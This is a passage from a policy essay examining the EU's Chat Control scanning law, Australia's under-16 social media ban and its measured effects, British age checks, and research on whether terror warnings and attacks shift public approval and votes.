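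The governments adopted the text on 2 July and sent it back to the Parliament for a second reading. At that stage, members can reject the text only with a majority of all 720 seats, so absences and abstentions make rejection harder. On 9 July more members voted against the revived rules than for them, but the rules still passed, as a later update to Netzwoche's *EU-Parlament bringt Chatkontrolle zurück* (2025) reported.

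| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question before the Parliament | Extend the temporary rules to April 2028 | Bring them back until April 2028 |
| What opponents needed | More votes than supporters | A majority of all members, present or not |
| Vote | 228 for, 311 against | More against than for |
| Result | The rules lapsed | The rules returned, without encrypted messages |

Parliament leaned against scanning both times but prevailed only once. In July, supporters only had to keep opponents below 361 votes, so they did not need to persuade a majority that the matter was urgent.

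Members can amend a text at second reading only with the same large majority, and one set of amendments got it. The final rules, set out in the Council of the EU's July note under the same title, do not apply to messages "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". Supporters of scanning probably gave up little, since companies were mostly scanning unencrypted services anyway. But the vote shows that protecting encryption had broader support than ending voluntary scanning did. The governments accepted the change on 23 July.

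### Encryption and the talks on a permanent law

Official and leaked accounts differ on what negotiators have agreed about encryption in the permanent law. Meister, who published internal papers from May, reported that negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content from the law. According to the June note from the Council of the EU, encrypted communications remain covered, but companies would not have to decrypt them or create access to them.

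Neither version would force a company to break its encryption, but under the second, an encrypted app might have to assess its risks and check its users' ages. The governments want to require age checks on messaging services where adults might groom children, while the Parliament wants them to be optional.

By autumn 2026 the main dispute was over unencrypted private messages. The governments wanted companies to remain free to scan everyone's messages, while the Parliament wanted searches aimed at particular users, with a judge's approval, and only for known material. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reports that the governments worried that searches limited to individual suspects would find less abuse material than companies were already finding. The worry is reasonable, since nobody can name suspects whom no one has yet noticed, but the same reasoning would count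 against requiring suspicion for almost any kind of search.

A German diplomatic cable of 18 November 2026 records private talks between governments. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine countries wanted companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. France presented its acceptance of the encryption exclusion as a concession. Spain's representative cited more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish groups had found on TikTok.

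The Spanish example is shocking but has little to do with the disputed question of whether companies need to search private conversations. Most TikTok videos are public, and according to the June note, companies need no special legal permission to search public content. A listener who is thinking about the videos may not notice the difference between public and private content.

Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, has tried to break the deadlock. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports from the cable that Ireland considered approaching the leaders of the Parliament's political groups instead of the groups' negotiators. Ireland denied contacting the leaders. A later leak suggests that it also proposed to drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warned that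 companies could then choose to use client-side scanning, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Users would have no more say in this than if scanning were mandatory.

National ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a negotiating mandate. Reuter, writing that afternoon, did not report the outcome and thought it far from certain that the talks would end on schedule. The next round, which the negotiators hope will be the last, is due on 8 December. Even if it fails, the temporary rules will apply until April 2028.

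### What child-protection groups and scientists argue

*Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and helps remove them, had told the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" unless negotiators agreed "without delay". The deadline is partly political, because the temporary rules are in force for another 16 months. But companies are unlikely to invest in detection when the permission for it has already lapsed twice. In the November cable, the Commission's representative likewise said that legal uncertainty kept some companies from searching widely.

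The foundation wrote in November 2025 that matching known images works, is already in use and preserves privacy, because the software compares fingerprints and nobody looks at an innocent picture. ECPAT, an international network against the sexual exploitation of children, has argued that protection should not depend on which companies choose to look for abuse material. Both groups also point out that victims' privacy matters too. Someone whose abuse was filmed years ago may know that strangers still share the film, and removing copies helps that person even if nobody is arrested.

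In July 2023, more than 400 computer scientists signed the first of the open letters against the proposal. They argued that abusers can evade image matching by altering a picture slightly, and that someone could make a harmless-looking picture that triggers a false match. They said programs that look for new images or grooming would make many mistakes when applied to billions of messages. They also made the familiar objections to client-side scanning and warned that it would give criminals and hostile states something new to attack.

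More than 500 researchers signed another letter in September 2025, before the planned Danish vote. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 signed a third on 1 December 2026, which called on the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, has campaigned against the law for years.

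The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their strongest arguments cover different cases. The charity's claim is strongest for known images on unencrypted services. The scientists are most convincing on new images and grooming, which software can't identify with certainty, and on encrypted messages, which have to be scanned on the phone itself. One could accept both arguments and permit only the matching of known images, which is close to what Italy proposed in 2025.

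The Parliament's negotiators have resisted even that if it means searching everyone. They object to searching people without suspicion, so a more accurate program would not end the dispute. Neither scientists nor child-protection charities have special authority on whether such searches are acceptable. The Commission's own evaluation hasn't settled the question either. It gives no clear answer on whether mass scanning is proportionate, according to a representative of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft cited by anoni.net.

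### Why urgency was not enough

The simplest explanation is that the Commission had to persuade too many people. It needed a large majority of governments and then a majority in the Parliament, and a court could still have struck the law down. A frightening argument that convinces 60% of decision-makers wins easily when a single majority vote decides, but it can fail for years when a minority can block the law. The two votes of 2026 are the best evidence for this, because the outcome reversed when the rules changed, even though the balance of opinion stayed the same.

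Expert dissent probably mattered most when it came from lawyers, because ministers can dismiss an outside scientist more easily than their own lawyers. The EU's data protection authorities criticised the proposal in July 2022. The Council's own legal service did the same in April 2023, and Meister reports that it considers suspicionless scanning of private communications unlawful, even when voluntary. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in the Parliament, said her side was unyielding because a law allowing mass surveillance would not survive in court.

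Organised opposition seems to have influenced the most visible decisions. Campaigners wrote to politicians in large numbers before the vote planned for October 2025, and the German government then publicly ruled out suspicionless scanning. By June 2026, German officials in closed meetings were favouring broad voluntary scanning, according to leaked minutes that Meister describes. This contrast fits the theory that politicians respond to what voters can see, because voluntary scanning attracts less attention than compulsory scanning and few voters follow a working group in Brussels. But German ministers may simply have disagreed with each other, since the justice and interior ministries belong to different parties.

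The temporary rules also give the companies what they asked for. Signal had threatened to leave the EU if the law forced it to weaken its encryption, and large platforms that already scanned their unencrypted services wanted legal permission to continue. As with the Clipper Chip, it is hard to tell how much the public argument mattered, because industry was pushing in the same direction.

The Commission still got part of what it wanted. A temporary exception from 2021 is due to last until at least 2028, and most governments want to make it permanent. The proposal also survived more than three years of failure in the Council. A bill with a less sympathetic purpose than fighting child abuse, such as fighting tax fraud, might have been abandoned after the second or third attempt, though there is no way to test this.

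This one law therefore shows that child protection isn't enough by itself to get compulsory scanning through a system with many vetoes. It doesn't show how much each obstacle contributed, because the vetoes, lawyers, scientists and campaigners all impeded scanning at the same time.

Britain offers a rough comparison. Security researchers raised much the same objections to its Online Safety Act, and encrypted messaging companies threatened to leave. But the government had a secure majority in the House of Commons, and the Act became law in October 2023. It lets the regulator make companies use approved technology to find abuse material, even in private messages. Ministers conceded only that the regulator would not use this power on encrypted services until suitable technology existed. British experts were no less critical than European ones, which suggests that the outcome depended more on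 how many parties could block the law than on how strongly experts opposed it.

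## Age limits for social media and what followed

In November 2024, Australia's Parliament took eight days to pass a law that bars children under 16 from holding accounts on the largest social media services. The law took effect on 10 December 2025, so researchers can now compare what politicians promised with what happened.

### From a book to a law

Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, traces the law to his wife. In CBS News' *Australia's new social media ban for kids started with a mom*, he recalls that she finished *The Anxious Generation* and told him, "You better do something about this!" The 2024 book, by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, blames smartphones and social media for a rise in teenage mental illness.

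The Star's *Australian social media ban started with call to act by politician's wife* (2024) recounts that federal opposition lawmakers had already begun calling for age limits during a legal fight between X and the online safety regulator over content about two knife attacks in Sydney that April. In May, News Corp, the country's biggest newspaper publisher, launched a campaign called "Let Them Be Kids" for a ban on under-16s. For months, its papers and a parliamentary inquiry aired accounts from parents whose children had harmed or killed themselves after online bullying or body image problems. News Corp also had a commercial grievance, because Meta had announced in March that it would stop paying Australian publishers for news, though that does not make the parents' accounts untrue.

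In June the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, promised an age limit of 16 within 100 days of taking office. Malinauskas presented a state plan for under-14s in September, and the next day Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he would legislate nationally. In November he settled on 16. An election was due by the following May, and Albanese needed popular policies. *Under-16 social media ban supported by 77% as economic sentiment lifts* (Beaumont, 2024) reported that the two sides were tied and that Albanese's net approval was minus 20. Both main parties backed the bill. Albanese's Labor Party won the election easily, but the age limit can't explain much of the victory, since the opposition had promised the same thing.

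The Senate inquiry into the bill gave the public one day to comment and received about 15,000 submissions. In October more than 140 academics and organisations had signed an open letter arguing that a ban was too blunt a tool. Haidt backed the ban, and a petition supporting it had more than 100,000 signatures. Pryse Jones, in *A ban, a billionaire and broken trust*, accuses the government of putting News Corp's interests ahead of the advice of youth mental health experts.

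The one-day consultation is hard to justify on child-protection grounds, because the law gave companies a year to prepare. The government could have heard evidence for another month and shortened the preparation period by a month, but it would have missed the end of the parliamentary year, with an election due soon after. In the government's defence, an unfinished bill lapses at an election, and a longer inquiry would have given the platforms more time to lobby.

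### Did politicians lead voters or follow them?

Voters wanted some kind of action before any of these announcements. The University of Sydney's *Digital policy as problem space* reviews 22 surveys from 2019 to 2024 and finds a demand that governments "do something" about social media and its impact on young people, which is much vaguer than a demand for an age limit of 16.

Support for a ban was 61% in August 2024, after the News Corp campaign began and Dutton made his promise but before Albanese announced his plan. By late November, YouGov put it at 77%. The rise suggests that politicians also influenced voters, especially once both parties agreed.

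Differences in wording may explain part of it. YouGov (2024), probably the source of the August figure, asked about a ban for Australians "16 or under", which would have included 16-year-olds, whom the bill left out. But it had first asked people whether they had ever thought a relative or friend should use social media less, which probably raised support.

When the law took effect, one poll found 67% in favour, 15% opposed and 18% undecided. Support among people with an opinion was therefore 82%, no lower than in YouGov's November 2024 results, which had no undecided group. Monash University's *4 in 5 Australian adults support social media ban for kids* reports 79% support in a survey of 1,598 adults the same week.

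DW's *Most in Germany want Australia-style social media ban* (2024) reports that a large majority of some 2,000 Germans supported a similar ban, though they had not lived through the Australian campaign. Worry about social media was therefore probably widespread already. Newspapers and the opposition turned this worry into a demand for a particular law, Albanese followed them, and his support then persuaded more voters. No survey tracked the same people through 2024, so this sequence is an inference from dates.

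### What happened to the accounts

eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, a January 2026 announcement by the regulator, quoted its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, as "very pleased". Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of those accounts must have been duplicates or dormant. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), published in March, added about 310,000 accounts but explained that these totals don't show how many children lost access.

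Surveys of families are more informative. eSafety surveyed parents for the March document, then surveyed children directly for *Early days, early insights* (2026). *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study in the *BMJ*, and Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports on another in *JAMA Pediatrics*.

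| Study | Respondents | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety, parents | 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 | 49.7% said their child had an account | 31.3% |
| eSafety, children | 803 children aged 10 to 15 | 52.4% had an account; 85.9% used a restricted service | 42.1%; 81.5% |
| Barnes and colleagues | 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16 when the law began | 78% of those aged 14 and 15 used social media daily | 69% |
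| *JAMA Pediatrics* | 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 | Daily use in a separate group, surveyed in 2024 | Similar daily use; 105 of the 136 had kept or created an account |

Parents reported a larger fall in accounts than children did. This may be partly because the surveys covered different ages, but some parents may also not have known what their children were doing. In the survey of children and their parents, the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, so the law may have made some use harder for parents to see.

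Most children who stayed on social media did so without much effort. Half of those who still had an account told eSafety that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. Another 18% said the platform had guessed their age wrongly, and 37% had listed their age as 16 or over. In the *BMJ* study, 15 to 19% had used a fake account and 6 to 11% a private browser. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that between 9 and 29% had used someone else's account.

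The regulator blames the platforms, and it has an interest in doing so because it is preparing to take them to court. But Barnes and colleagues also found weak age checks, the most common of which was asking users to state their own age.

Barnes and colleagues tested the law's effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups should be nearly alike except that the law covers only the younger one, so a sudden jump in use at 16 would suggest that the law was working. The study found no clear jump, but its sample was only large enough to detect one of about 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Daily use fell by nine points among those aged 14 and 15 and rose by nine among those over 16, which is consistent with a modest effect.

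Three months after the law took effect, eSafety found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, distress or general wellbeing. About 65% of children said the law had not affected them, 20% reported a negative effect and 12% a positive one. Before the law began, 44% had expected a negative effect. Most of the children were still using social media, so the unchanged wellbeing figures don't show that it is harmless.

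The government responded to these results by seeking more power. In *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a June bill to raise the maximum fine to A$99 million and let Inman Grant demand board minutes and internal emails. In *Social media ban*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the communications minister, Anika Wells, said in October that Inman Grant was preparing a court case over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, though Inman Grant had not yet filed one. To win, she must prove that a company failed to take "reasonable steps", which eSafety says depends partly on what better checks would have cost. Meta says it has removed access to more than 750,000 accounts.

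iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that ministers have likened the law to minimum drinking ages. Inman Grant said in August that the aim was long-term cultural change, according to MLex (2026). Both are reasonable defences of a law in its first year, but they are hard to disprove because neither includes a date by which children's use should have fallen.

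Voters have been patient with the ban. In early 2026, YouGov found that 59% of adults thought it had been effective so far, and parents' support stayed at about 68% between eSafety's two surveys. This fits Bueno de Mesquita's argument that governments gain from measures people can see. But parents may also value the law for other reasons, since about half told eSafety that it made them feel supported.

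### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge point out that depression and self-harm among American teenagers, especially girls, rose sharply from about 2012, as smartphones became common, and that some other countries saw similar rises. They argue that phones displaced sleep and time with friends, and that heavy users of social media are more often depressed. Haidt also cites a 2022 study by Luca Braghieri and colleagues, which used Facebook's arrival at American colleges at different times and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, although the study covers college students in the 2000s rather than 13-year-olds using TikTok.

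In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. Eating potatoes had a similarly small association with wellbeing. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied that averaging over television, games and social media, and over boys and girls, hid a larger link between heavy social media use and poor wellbeing among girls. The psychologist Candice Odgers objected in a 2024 *Nature* review of Haidt's book that the causation may run the other way, because teenagers who are already unhappy use social media more.

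Later work has mostly found weak or uneven links between social media use and poor mental health in adolescents. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that reviews of reviews find only small associations, but accept that harmful content and social comparison could hurt young adolescents. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, conclude that the evidence does not support a simple link between screen time and harm, and that a child's vulnerability and the content they see matter more.

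1News' *Some social media use can benefit teen mental health* (2026) covers a study of more than 100,000 Australian pupils in which moderate users generally had the best wellbeing. Non-users and the heaviest users were at higher risk of poor wellbeing.

The result for non-users seems to contradict Haidt, but he argues that a child without social media is lonely partly because everyone else is on it. If so, comparing users with non-users misses harm done to the whole group. This is also his main reason for wanting a law and not just advice to parents, since children who stay off would not be left out if the ban covered everyone. Australian evidence gives this some support, as the share of children who agreed that those without social media were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. But use barely changed, and eSafety suggests that publicity may have caused the shift.

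The disagreement over policy is smaller than it looks. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports research suggesting that starting later may help, and that parents and schools may matter as much as restricting access.

Some of the harms that motivated the law are separate from the dispute about depression. An Australian government study, cited in *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), found that about 70% of social media users aged 10 to 15 had seen harmful content and 14% had experienced grooming behaviour. An age limit on accounts is poorly suited to preventing these harms, because children can watch many videos without an account and adults can approach them in games and messaging apps, which children used more often after the law began.

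Concern was therefore justified, and there was a reasonable case for trying an age limit. But politicians who described social media as the known cause of a mental health crisis claimed more than the evidence showed. A trial in a few regions before a national law would have tested Haidt's argument better than anything published so far.

### British age checks and what adults will hand over

Britain has had stricter age checks since 25 July 2025, but only for certain content, not for social media accounts in general. Under the Online Safety Act, pornography sites must use "highly effective" methods to keep out under-18s, and services that children are likely to use must shield them from material such as encouragement of self-harm. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that clicking "I am over 18" is not enough, but a credit card, a digital identity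 check or a facial age estimate can be. According to Biometric Update, the biggest platforms had until 30 September 2025 to prove to the regulator, Ofcom, that they complied.

Ofcom reported within months that the ten most visited pornography sites had introduced checks. It has fined companies that did not, including the pornography operator AVS Group, which it fined £1 million. Many users turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a visitor appear to be in another country. Daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the deadline to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November, according to Ofcom. These figures do not separate children from adults who dislike showing identification, so they cannot measure how many children got around the checks.

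When Nigel Farage's Reform UK party promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said Farage was on the side of people like Jimmy Savile, the late television presenter notorious for abusing children. Farage said he objected to censorship and to how easily children could evade the age checks.

An Ipsos poll that August found that about seven in ten Britons supported the checks. Fewer than four in ten said they would be likely to provide proof of age to use a social media site, and only about one in seven said the same of a pornography site. Embarrassment surely explains some of the second figure, but many people who support age checks also seem to think of them as being for other people.

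Australian polls mostly asked about the limit without mentioning its drawbacks. During the debate, the government promised that it would not force users to share personal details, according to AP News (2024), and the law bars platforms from making government identification the only option for proving age. In the Monash University survey, support was lowest among people aged 18 to 24, the adults most likely to be mistaken for 15-year-olds, at 72%, compared with 87% among those aged 65 and over.

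### Why better checks intrude more

A platform can ask users their age without collecting much information, but any child can lie. Facial age estimation is harder to fool, but it can't reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. To stop nearly all 15-year-olds, a company has to set a higher threshold, for example by accepting only faces that look 19 or older, and then ask many older teenagers and young-looking adults for documents.

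Repeated attempts make the problem worse. eSafety found that some platforms let children retake the same test until they passed. If a 15-year-old has an independent 30% chance of passing each time, the chance of passing within five attempts is 83%.

Documents are more accurate, but a company that collects them can expose them in a breach. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that an attack on a contractor might have exposed photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, who had sent them to settle disputes about their age. A platform can instead infer age from behaviour. Stanciuc describes how Meta uses AI to search posts, profiles and captions for clues such as birthday parties and school grades. Adults can then avoid showing a passport, though Meta has to search their posts too.

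Under European Commission guidelines, companies should judge a method by its accuracy, reliability, resistance to evasion, intrusiveness and fairness to different groups, and choose the least intrusive when several work about equally well. Lueks and colleagues observe that European law as a whole favours designs such as anonymous age tokens. A trusted organisation checks a person's age once and issues a digital token that proves only that they are old enough, so the website never learns who they are. This makes the tradeoff much better, though a child could still borrow a parent's phone. Meta wants the operating system or app store to check age once, which would be simpler for users and would move the work to Apple and Google.

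### The governments that followed

In an interview for Time's *Australia’s Leader Takes On Social Media. Can He Win?*, Haidt predicted that "if the age restriction goes well in Australia", the policy would spread very quickly. Other governments took it up before anyone knew whether it had gone well there. The British government announced a plan for under-16s in June 2026, about three months after eSafety had reported that roughly seven in ten children with Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok accounts had kept them. France's National Assembly has passed a limit of 15. Barnes and colleagues list Denmark, Malaysia, Poland, Slovenia and Spain among the countries considering a limit, and Xinhua also lists Greece, Norway and Türkiye.

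These governments were not necessarily ignoring the evidence. Britain plans restrictions beyond Australia's and already has experience with stronger age checks. Wells is also trying to build an alliance of countries to press the largest technology companies on child safety, and platforms may find several hostile regulators harder to ignore than one.

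## What statistics on attacks, warnings and votes show

Australia's age limit is a single case, so it can't show whether voters usually reward officials for acting on fear. Researchers have looked for a pattern by comparing many warnings, attacks and elections with what voters thought or did next. Nearly all of this work concerns terrorism, partly because attacks and alerts have dates that researchers can match with polls. The work applies to technology only by analogy, except for a few polls about surveillance.

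### Terror warnings and presidential approval

In 2004 Robb Willer, a doctoral student in sociology at Cornell University, tested whether terror warnings raised President George W. Bush's approval ratings. He compared 131 Gallup polls with 26 occasions between February 2001 and May 2004 when a federal agency reported a greater threat, according to Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Government terrorist warnings boost President Bush’s approval ratings, a Cornell sociologist finds* (2004). The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004) reported that Bush's approval rose by 2.75 percentage points on average in the week after a warning.

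Willer used time-series regression to estimate how presidential approval changed after a warning, controlling for other influences. These included approval in the previous four polls and events such as the invasion of Iraq, according to The Raw Prawn (2004), a blog that reviewed the results. Warnings more than a week old made no significant difference to approval. Willer called his tests of how long the effect lasted inconclusive, but a president who wanted to sustain approval through warnings would apparently have needed to issue them very often.

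Davis and Silver (2004), in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*, found no such rise. They were running telephone surveys, nationally and in Michigan, when the government issued several of its alerts, so they could compare people interviewed just before an alert with people interviewed in the six days after it. Alerts raised the share of people who were at least somewhat concerned about an attack by about five percentage points. That increase disappeared within a week, and approval of Bush did not change.

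Davis and Silver left the alert of 17 March 2003 out of their averages. The government raised the threat level that day as Bush gave Saddam Hussein an ultimatum, and Bush's approval rose sharply as the invasion of Iraq began. Counting the alert as an ordinary warning would have attributed the war's effect on his approval to the alert.

The main difficulty with all such studies is that warnings, real threats and approval can share causes, and researchers can adjust only for the causes they think of. The order of events can also mislead. If a White House tends to issue warnings just after approval dips, and most dips recover by themselves, approval would rise after warnings even if nobody had heard them. Willer's adjustment for earlier polls deals with part of this problem, but probably not all of it.

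The two results differ less than they seem to. Davis and Silver had few interviews on some of the critical days, so they could easily have missed a rise of two or three points. Willer had many more polls but was less able to separate the effect of warnings from that of other news. Together, the results suggest that warnings gave Bush a small, brief gain at most.

Neither study can show why the government issued the warnings. Many people suspected political motives, especially in August 2004, when Homeland Security Secretary Tom Ridge announced an alert days after the Democratic convention. He credited the intelligence behind it to "the president's leadership in the war against terror". Ridge wrote in a memoir that colleagues had pressed him to raise the alert level just before that year's election, and that he had wondered whether their reasons were political. He did not raise it, and he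 later denied accusing anyone of acting for political reasons.

### What television did with the alerts

American television news gave raised terrorism alerts much more coverage than lowered ones. *Post-9/11 Terrorism Threats, News Coverage, and Public Perceptions in the United States* (Nacos, Bloch-Elkon and Shapiro, 2007) examined 373 reports on the three main networks' evening news from October 2001 to December 2004. All 23 reports of a raised alert led the programme, compared with 13% of the reports of a lowered one. Reports of a raised national alert lasted 5 minutes and 20 seconds on average, compared with 1 minute and 34 seconds for a lowered one.

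In May 2003, CBS used 642 words to report a raised alert and 43 to report its end ten days later. NBC did not mention the end. These counts are solid evidence because they describe broadcasts and involve no assumptions about causes. They also help explain why an official might see little reason to announce that a danger has passed.

Nacos and colleagues also compared the number of threat statements officials made each month with monthly polls. In months with more statements, more people named terrorism as the country's most important problem (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match), and more people approved of Bush (0.68). These figures are much weaker evidence than the broadcast counts, because fear, official statements and Bush's approval were all high after September 2001 and then declined. Measures that decline over the same period will correlate even if none affects the others.

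Officials and broadcasters can't make people afraid of whatever they like. A Cato Institute paper on opinion trends points out that Americans fear terrorism but not genetically modified food, and that many remained unmoved by apocalyptic warnings about global warming. Studies of successful scares leave out the warnings people have forgotten.

### Attacks as natural experiments

A natural experiment uses an event that divides people almost as randomly as a researcher would. Opinion surveys often stay open for weeks, and sometimes a terrorist attack happens during one. Nobody scheduled the interviews around the attack, so the people interviewed the day before and the day after should be similar, and if their answers differ, the attack is the likely reason.

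The method can still go wrong, as research on the May 2017 Manchester concert bombing shows. Mirya Holman, Jennifer Merolla and Elizabeth Zechmeister found that people interviewed after the bombing rated the prime minister, Theresa May, lower than those interviewed before, and suggested that voters punish female leaders after attacks. Horiuchi and Johnson (2026), in *Reassessing Gendered Reactions to Terrorist Attacks*, reanalysed the same survey, conducted during an election campaign, and found that May's ratings had been falling steadily throughout. Once they allowed for that decline, the bombing made no significant difference to her ratings.

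A steady decline in a leader's approval can easily look like the effect of an attack. If approval falls by 0.3 points a day, the average for the 15 days after any date will be 4.5 points below the average for the 15 days before it, whether or not anything happened on that date.

Horiuchi and Johnson found no drop in a separate Gallup survey either, and no gain for male leaders after attacks in several African countries. They also describe Amélie Godefroidt's review of earlier studies, in which she found that attacks raise support for governments modestly on average, perhaps mainly because of the American reaction to September 2001. Bush's approval rose from 51% to 86% within days of those attacks. That rise shaped much of what people believe about fear and politics, but it now looks like an exception.

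The effect of an attack also seems to depend on who carried it out. *Terrorism, perpetrators and polarization* (Bove, Di Leo and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 60,000 survey responses from the week before and the week after four British attacks. Far-right extremists committed two of them, the murder of the MP Jo Cox in 2016 and an attack on Muslim worshippers at Finsbury Park in 2017. Islamist extremists committed the other two, the Manchester bombing and the 2019 stabbing at London Bridge.

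Bove and colleagues measured polarisation as the gap between how much a person liked the Conservatives and how much they liked Labour, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap shrank by 0.17 after the far-right attacks and grew by 0.09 after the Islamist ones. Both changes are small, and they concern feelings about parties, not support for new powers.

They also found that after an Islamist attack, the share of people who named terrorism as the country's most important issue rose by about 24 percentage points, almost five times the rise after far-right attacks. If officials choose threats that voters will respond to, this gives them a reason to talk more about Islamist terrorism than far-right terrorism. But the survey included this question around only one of the two Islamist attacks, so part of the difference could be due to that particular attack.

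### Who gains votes

Even when fear changes votes, the government does not necessarily benefit. The best evidence comes from Israel, where attacks have been frequent and have struck some towns but not others. *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?* (Berrebi and Klor, 2008) uses these differences to estimate that an attack in a locality in the three months before an election raised right-wing parties' share of the local vote by 1.35 percentage points. In a closely divided country, an effect of that size could decide an election if it occurred in enough places.

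In left-leaning localities, deaths from local attacks moved voters to the right, but deaths in other places increased support for the left. Attacks may therefore polarize voters as well as shift them in one direction.

The main doubt is whether terrorists choose the time and place of their attacks for political reasons. A group that wanted to influence an election, or punish a town for its politics, would attack where and when votes were already shifting. Hlavac's *Comment on Claude Berrebi and Esteban F. Klor (2008)* questioned whether Berrebi and Klor had dealt with this possibility well enough.

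In a 2014 study, Anna Getmansky and Thomas Zeitzoff examined how the threat of rockets from Gaza affected voting in Israel. The rockets' range grew during the 2000s as the technology improved, so towns that had once been safe came within reach regardless of how they voted. Right-wing parties' share of the vote was two to six percentage points higher in places within range. The study measures the effect of living under a threat, whether or not a rocket had landed nearby. However, the towns that came into range were all in the south and may have been changing for other reasons.

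The Israeli results fit issue ownership, Petrocik's idea that voters turn to the party they already trust on a problem. They are weaker evidence on whether governments gain from fear, because the right was sometimes in opposition.

Spain's governing conservatives unexpectedly lost the election of March 2004, three days after bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed more than 190 people. José Montalvo compared votes cast in Spain with those of Spaniards abroad, who had voted before the bombing, and concluded that the attack had reduced support for the government. But ministers had first blamed the Basque separatist group ETA while evidence pointed to Islamists, and many voters already opposed Spain's part in the Iraq war. Voters may have been punishing the government for perceived dishonesty or for its foreign policy, rather than for failing to stop the bombers.

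Bush also lost his advantage among people worried about terrorism. In the first survey by Davis and Silver, from late 2001 and early 2002, 93% of the people who were very concerned about terrorism approved of him, compared with 76% of those who were not concerned at all. In Michigan in spring 2004, only 29% of the very concerned approved, compared with 59% of the unconcerned. The surveys covered different populations and worded the approval question differently, but those differences could hardly explain the reversal. Perhaps frightened people had lost faith in Bush, or people who disliked him had come to feel less safe under him.

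In *The Threat of Terrorism and Support for the 2008 Presidential Candidates*, Willer and Adams (2008) asked 1,282 Americans to rate news articles and showed a random half of the participants an additional article about an imminent al-Qaeda attack. That article made people more concerned about homeland security but did not change which candidate they preferred overall. Among moderates, it reduced support for John McCain, the candidate of President Bush's party. In Stanford News' *Terrorism drives nationalistic fervor in presidential politics, Stanford sociologist says* (2015), Willer concluded that leaders gain from a threat if voters view their policies on it favourably or at least neutrally, and risk heavy losses otherwise.

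If he is right, an official who talks up a threat risks their own reputation. These data include no example of the fear preacher Schneier describes, who cannot lose by warning of threats.

### What voters reward

Natural disasters offer a better test of whether voters reward prevention, because the government publishes what it spends both before and after them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief after a disaster, but not where it had spent more on preparedness, such as strengthening buildings or moving people off flood plains.

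Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, but a president would have won more votes by spending on relief after a disaster than on preparing for it.

The $15 figure is less certain than the finding about votes because the government did not hand out preparedness money at random, and counties that sought it may have been better run in other ways. A few very large disasters can also dominate any estimate of damage. But the money would still be well spent even if the return were far smaller than $15.

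The finding about votes also has more than one explanation. Relief often reaches people as a payment, so voters may be grateful for the money. They may also never learn that a preparedness project exists. Bueno de Mesquita's model of overspending on visible measures likewise assumes that voters notice some measures more than others.

This seems to contradict Di Lonardo and Dragu's model, in which fear of losing office leads to too much prevention. They can both be right only if voters blame a president for a terrorist attack but not for a hurricane, which is plausible because people expect the government to prevent only the attack. A president can also recover politically from a natural disaster by responding well. Child protection is probably closer to natural disasters, since voters rarely have a specific event to judge by.

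### How long fear lasts

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked since 2004 whether people worry more that anti-terrorism policies have gone too far in restricting civil liberties or not far enough to protect the country.

| Date | Recent event | Not far enough | Too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | | 49% | 29% |
| January 2010 | Attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day | 58% | 27% |
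| October 2010 | | 47% | 32% |
| July 2013 | Snowden disclosures | 35% | 47% |
| September 2014 | Rise of Islamic State | 50% | 35% |
| December 2015 | Attacks in Paris and San Bernardino | 56% | 28% |

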